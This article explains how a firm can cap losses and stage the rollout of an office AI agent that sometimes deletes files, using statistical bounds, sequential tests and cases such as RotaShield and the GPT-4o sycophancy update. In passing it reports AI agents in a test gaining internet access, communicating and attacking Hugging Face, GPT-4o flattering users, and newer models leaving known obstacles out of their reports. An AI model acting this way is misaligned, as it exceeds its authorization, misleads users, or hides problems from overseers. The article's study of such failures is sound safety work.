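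Without a cap, the average cost of a deletion depends almost entirely on the tail index, which the firm does not know. With a $200 cap, the average is between $30 and $78 for all three tail indices, and it cannot exceed $200 for any tail. The firm can then multiply the cap by the upper bound on the failure rate. The pilot results are consistent with up to 3,000 deletions a month, so the expected harm is at most $600,000 a month, whatever the tail. At the tolerable rate of 10 deletions a month, the limit is $2,000 a month.

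Permissions are the most direct way to impose a cap. The firm could let the agent delete files only in the folder the user has opened, and no more than ten in a session. Limiting the number of files may not fully limit the harm, since one of the ten could be the only copy of a signed contract, so customers would also have to mark their most valuable folders as off limits.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss without stopping the agent from working. For example, the agent could move files to a recycle bin that it has no permission to empty. The bin should keep files for longer than the support desk would need to deal with its worst month, which is ten months rather than one in the shared-fault example. Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong company. Nobody can reliably get the file back, so the firm has to control permission to send it.

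A cap that usually works can still leave much of the risk. Suppose the tail index is 0.8, customers could lose $4 billion in total, and the $200 cap fails in 1 deletion in 100. The average cost of a deletion then rises from $78 to about $120, because deletions where the cap fails average $4,500. The firm should therefore test the cap separately, for instance by telling the agent to delete a backup in a test account and checking that it cannot.

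In OpenAI's July test, agents gained internet access and a way to communicate with each other, though OpenAI had enabled neither, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since said that it will restrict internet access, isolate its agents more strictly and pause some activity if staff cannot quickly explain a security alert. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For an office agent, this favours caps that work without the agent's cooperation, such as the backup it cannot reach.

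The firm also needs a cap on total losses. Taleb and Cirillo point out that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, almost always limit the claim on each contract but may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, so one disaster can trigger them all. Similarly, a fault that costs each of 20,000 offices $200 on the same day costs $4 million in total, although no single loss exceeds the cap on each loss.

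Spreading the risk more widely is not a reliable substitute. Insurance works well when losses are independent and have a finite mean, because the total loss across a large pool is then predictable. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews how the usual results on diversification and risk sharing fail when the mean is infinite. Even with a finite mean, pooling gives little protection against a fault that affects every member.

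Launching in fewer offices limits the total loss. If the firm launched in 1,000 offices instead of 20,000, a shared fault capped at $200 per office could cost at most $200,000 in a day. A way to stop every copy of the agent at once would limit how many days the fault lasts. But the other 19,000 offices would lose the agent's benefits, and a false alarm would interrupt everyone's work. The firm can estimate these drawbacks from ordinary use, but it cannot estimate the harm from the worst deletion in a million that way.

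## Widening use in stages and checking the forecast

Launching the office agent in 1,000 offices instead of 20,000 limits the harm and gives the firm more data than the pilot did. In a staged release, or phased rollout, a developer gives access to a small share of the intended users, counts failures for a while, and adds more users only if the count is low enough. Each stage is another trial, in which customers use the system for their actual work.

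The firm should choose each stage's offices at random from those that want the agent, to avoid the bias of a volunteer pilot. It should expand use by adding offices rather than sessions per office.

### How large the next stage can be

After n sessions without a deletion, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the next stage has m sessions, the clean record is compatible with an expected number of deletions of up to

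deletions allowed in the next stage = 3 × m / n

Only the ratio of m to n matters. Starting from the 10,000-session pilot, the firm could reach a total of about 10 million sessions in any of these ways:

| Size of each stage, compared with all use so far | Deletions allowed in the next stage | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1 | about 24 |
| Equal | 3 | 10 |
| 3.3 times | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times | 30 | 3 |
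| 1,000 times | 3,000 | 1 |

The last row is the firm's original plan. In the second row, total use doubles at each stage and reaches 10.24 million sessions after ten doublings. That takes ten weeks if each stage lasts a week.

The firm can also start from the number of deletions it could put right and work back to the size of the stage:

largest next stage = tolerable number of deletions × n / 3

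If 10 deletions could be put right, the pilot justifies a next stage of about 33,000 sessions, or a month's use in 67 offices. The 3 in the bound becomes 4.74 after one deletion and 6.30 after two, as in the earlier table. After one deletion in 640,000 sessions, the next stage could have 1.35 million sessions.

These limits apply to the expected number, and the actual number can be higher by chance. Suppose y deletions occur over two periods with equal numbers of sessions. If the rate is constant, each deletion is equally likely to fall in either period, so the chance that the first period has none is (1/2)^y. This is 6% for four deletions and 3% for five. After a period with no deletions, the support desk should therefore prepare for four, not three.

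Staging limits the harm when the agent is worse than the firm hopes. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the pilot had no deletions, and the firm halts the release at the end of the first stage with a deletion. Customers will suffer about 1.5 deletions on average before the halt if each stage equals all use so far, and about 5 if each stage is ten times all use so far. Launching everywhere at once would cause 100 in the first month. With the slower schedule, though, most offices wait weeks or months for an agent that may be as good as the firm hopes.

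### Why repeated checks need a stricter rule

Halting at the first deletion is too strict for a firm that tolerates 10 deletions a month. An agent with half the tolerable rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten doublings without a deletion. The firm needs a rule that allows for some deletions, and it will apply that rule many times as the data come in.

The firm might recalculate the 95% bound after every deletion and approve the agent as soon as the bound falls to 1 in 1 million. It would then approve the agent after 3.00 million sessions with no deletions, 4.74 million with one, 6.30 million with two or 7.75 million with three. An agent that fails at exactly 1 in 1 million has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points. The three later chances to pass add 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.4%, for a total of about 11%, more than double the error the firm thought it was accepting.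 With no limit on the number of checks, such an agent would eventually pass.

The problem comes from giving the agent more ways to pass, not from checking often. If the agent can pass only by completing 3 million sessions without a deletion, the firm can check every hour without causing this problem.

The firm could divide the 5% among the planned checks, as it would among several versions of the agent. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the number of clean sessions needed rises from 3.00 million to 4.38 million. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows any number of checks. The firm names a good rate, g, and a bad rate, t. After x deletions in n sessions, it calculates how many times as likely that record would be at the bad rate as at the good one:

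ratio = (t/g)^x × e^(−(t − g)n)

The ratio starts at 1. With g at 1 in 10 million and t at 1 in 1 million, each deletion multiplies it by 10 and each million sessions multiplies it by 0.41. The firm halts the release if the ratio reaches 20 and approves the agent if it falls to 1/20:

| Deletions so far | Halt if they all occur within | Approve after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 3.3 million sessions |
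| 1 | never | 5.9 million |
| 2 | 1.8 million sessions | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 4.3 million | 11.0 million |

For an agent at the good rate, the ratio averages 1 however long the firm watches. If more than 1 in 20 such agents ever reached a ratio of 20, the firm could stop counting for each one when it got there, and the average would exceed 1. The chance of ever halting a good agent is therefore at most 5%, whether the firm checks weekly or after every session. By the same argument, the chance of approving a bad agent is also limited. These limits don't apply to agents between the two rates, such as one that fails once in 3 million sessions.

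On the doubling schedule, total use passes 3.3 million sessions only in the ninth stage. Until then, customers are using an agent that the firm has not shown to be tolerable, so the firm needs to limit the size of each stage as well as run the test.

### Deletions that nobody has reported yet

A stage can also look clean because nobody has told the firm about its failures. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If the firm hears of a share s of deletions, a record with no reports gives

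upper bound = 3 / (s × n)

If the firm hears of only half the deletions, the bound doubles. A stage equal to all use so far could then contain six deletions instead of three, and the firm would hear of about three of them. To keep the possible deletions per stage at three, the firm would have to limit each stage to half of all use so far, and reaching 10 million sessions would take about 17 stages instead of ten. The sequential test would need 6.7 million sessions without a report instead of 3.3 million.

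Delay has a similar effect, and rapid growth makes it worse. Suppose users eventually report every deletion but take 30 days on average to notice, with the same chance of noticing on each day. If use doubles every week, half of all sessions so far took place in the past week, and users have reported only about 11% of the deletions from those. Over all sessions so far, they have reported about 26%. A firm with no reports might set the upper limit for deletions in the next stage at 3, when it should be about 11. If the firm waits another 30 days with the agent still in the same offices but counts only sessions from before the wait, the share of deletions reported rises to 73% and the upper limit falls to about 4.

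To correct for deletions nobody has noticed yet, the firm can weight each session by the chance that a deletion in it would have been noticed by now. To estimate that chance, the firm could, with customers' consent, remove some dummy folders and record how many users report them missing, and when. This probably underestimates the chance for real losses, because people notice a missing contract sooner than a missing dummy folder.

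### RotaShield: a rare harm after clean trials

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and American regulators licensed the RotaShield vaccine against it on 31 August 1998. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the American public health agency CDC, reports 5 cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials before licensing. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The comparison group had 1 case among 4,633 infants. The State of Oregon gives a p-value of 0.67, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three. Three of the five cases came six or seven days after a dose, a cluster that the totals do not show.

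Intussusception also occurs without a vaccine, in 1 of every 2,000 to 3,000 infants in their first year. CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The trials would therefore have included only one or two extra cases among several that would have happened anyway. An unauthorised deletion is easier to attribute, because the logs record whether the agent did it.

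CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* recounts that in July 1999, after 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants, CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* sets those 15 reports against 1.5 million doses, or 1 per 100,000 doses. The reports came from a passive system, which relies on doctors and parents to submit them. A full course is three doses, so 1.5 million doses are enough for 500,000 infants, and CDC's estimate implies 50 to 100 extra cases among them. Even if the vaccine caused all 15 reported cases, the system had picked up only 15% to 30% of the extra cases. The reports were a poor measure of the rate, but they were enough to justify stopping use of the vaccine and investigating.

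HealthDay's *Rotavirus Vaccine Danger Questioned* describes contrary evidence from a study of over a million children in ten states, which found slightly fewer hospital admissions for intussusception while RotaShield was in use. But only a little more than a quarter of the children had received a dose. By CDC's estimate, the vaccine would have raised admissions in the whole group by roughly 5% to 15%, and ordinary variation between years could hide an increase of that size.

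Manufacturers tested RotaShield's two successors, Rotarix and RotaTeq, on more than 60,000 infants each. If half of them received the vaccine, a risk like RotaShield's would have caused three to six extra cases of intussusception, enough to give some warning. The trials showed no link, but surveillance after approval in several countries found 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, according to NEJM Journal Watch. At that rate, a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants would include about 0.3 to 1.8 extra cases, so only wide use could reveal the risk.

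### The GPT-4o update: a trial that measured the wrong thing

A small stage does not help if its measurements record the failure as a success. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

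OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run fixed tests before any user sees the model, generally looked good. The results also looked good in an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it.

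People often like agreeable answers, so their ratings could not expose this fault. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thinks this probably made it more agreeable. Ten times as many users in the A/B test would have shown more precisely how much people liked the model, but would not have exposed the fault. The office firm would make the same mistake by judging its pilot on satisfaction scores, because users may enjoy a tidy folder for weeks before they notice that a file is missing.

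OpenAI also completed the rollout before the problem became clear. It began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If OpenAI had paused for a few days at a small share of users and looked for the right signs, it would have spared most other users.

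OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers won't be typical users, but they can describe problems that no existing metric covers.

### Limited and withheld releases in late 2026

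By the second half of 2026, leading developers were regularly restricting or delaying new models. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts to keep hackers from misusing it (eNCA, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

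In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", the same kind of fault as an unauthorised deletion. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Six days later it began gradually offering paying customers a version of GPT-6.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations (Mynavi News, *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*, 2026). In October, by contrast, it had made GPT-6 available to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users (Geekweek, *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*).

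On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It paused because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If problems took 30 days on average to come to light, 14 days of observation would reveal 37% of them, and 60 to 90 days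 would reveal 86% to 95%.

Most of these restrictions limit access to people the developer trusts, which makes sense when the main fear is misuse. But a clean record among vetted experts does not bound how often the general public would misuse the model. A random sample of the public would give such a bound, but it would also let some attackers in. For accidental faults such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, a gradual release to ordinary customers is more informative than a release to trusted users. No developer appears to have published the number of failures at which it would widen, halt or reverse a release.

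### Where staging does not help

Staging works only if the firm can tolerate the failures it is waiting to observe. It can tolerate losing a draft, but not an office's only archive, which the agent could delete in the first week of the first stage. Ten doublings also fall far short of the 36 billion sessions needed to check the firm's limit for archives. Protections such as the separate backup therefore have to be in place before the first stage.

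Internal use is also a stage of deployment, and it can cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

Some failures rarely appear until many offices use the agent. Suppose each office shares folders with one partner, and data disappears only when both partners' agents tidy the same folder. A stage with a random 1% of the 20,000 offices would include about one such pair, while the full launch includes 10,000. Use rises 100-fold, but the opportunities for this fault rise 10,000-fold, so the stage-size formula would be far too optimistic. The firm can reduce this problem by admitting partners to the same stage, but that wouldn't help with attackers, who may ignore the agent until enough offices use it.

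Other failures take time to appear. Ten weekly stages that began in January would end in March, months before offices archive their files at the end of the year. A common-cause failure triggered by an outside change, such as new labels on shared folders, could also occur after the last stage. The firm should therefore keep the means to halt every copy of the agent even after full release.

Most developers also change a model between stages, and a new version can be worse in some respects. According to the system card thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted what they refuse.

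A new version should therefore start again with a small share of sessions. This need not be slow once the office agent is in wide use, because customers run 10,000 sessions every 43 minutes. The wait then depends mainly on how long people take to notice that something is missing.

### What to record so that others can check the forecast

A forecast is easy to defend afterwards if nobody wrote down what it covered. Suppose the firm has completed ten doublings with one reported deletion, and expects to hear of half of all deletions. Before the first month of full use, it could record:

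| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and permissions in use, with any later change logged by date |
| Failure | Deletion of data the user did not mean to delete, as judged from file logs by a named grader |
| Exposure | 10 million sessions in 20,000 offices |
| Forecast | 4 deletions, or 11 after the uplift |
| Upper bound | 9 deletions, from one report in 10.24 million sessions |
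| Reports expected | 2 without the uplift, counted 90 days after the month ends |
| Result that would contradict the forecast of 4 | 6 or more reports |
| Decision | Who can halt the release, and at what count |

The firm should use the same grader before and after release, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. It should also keep the forecasts for versions it decided not to release, or later readers will see only the forecasts for versions that passed.

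Someone outside the firm should hold a dated copy of the forecast. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same point about Anthropic's decision to move the start of its next training run from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the November date, so no outsider could verify the delay. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the commentator believes that something was delayed, but the dates still come only from Anthropic.

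Even with a complete record, it may take a while to tell whether a forecast was right. If there are really 11 deletions a month instead of 4, the firm can expect 5.5 reports a month, and there is only a 47% chance that the first month will bring the six or more needed to contradict the forecast of 4. Over a year, the firm can expect 24 reports if that forecast is right and 66 if the uplifted forecast of 11 is right, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.
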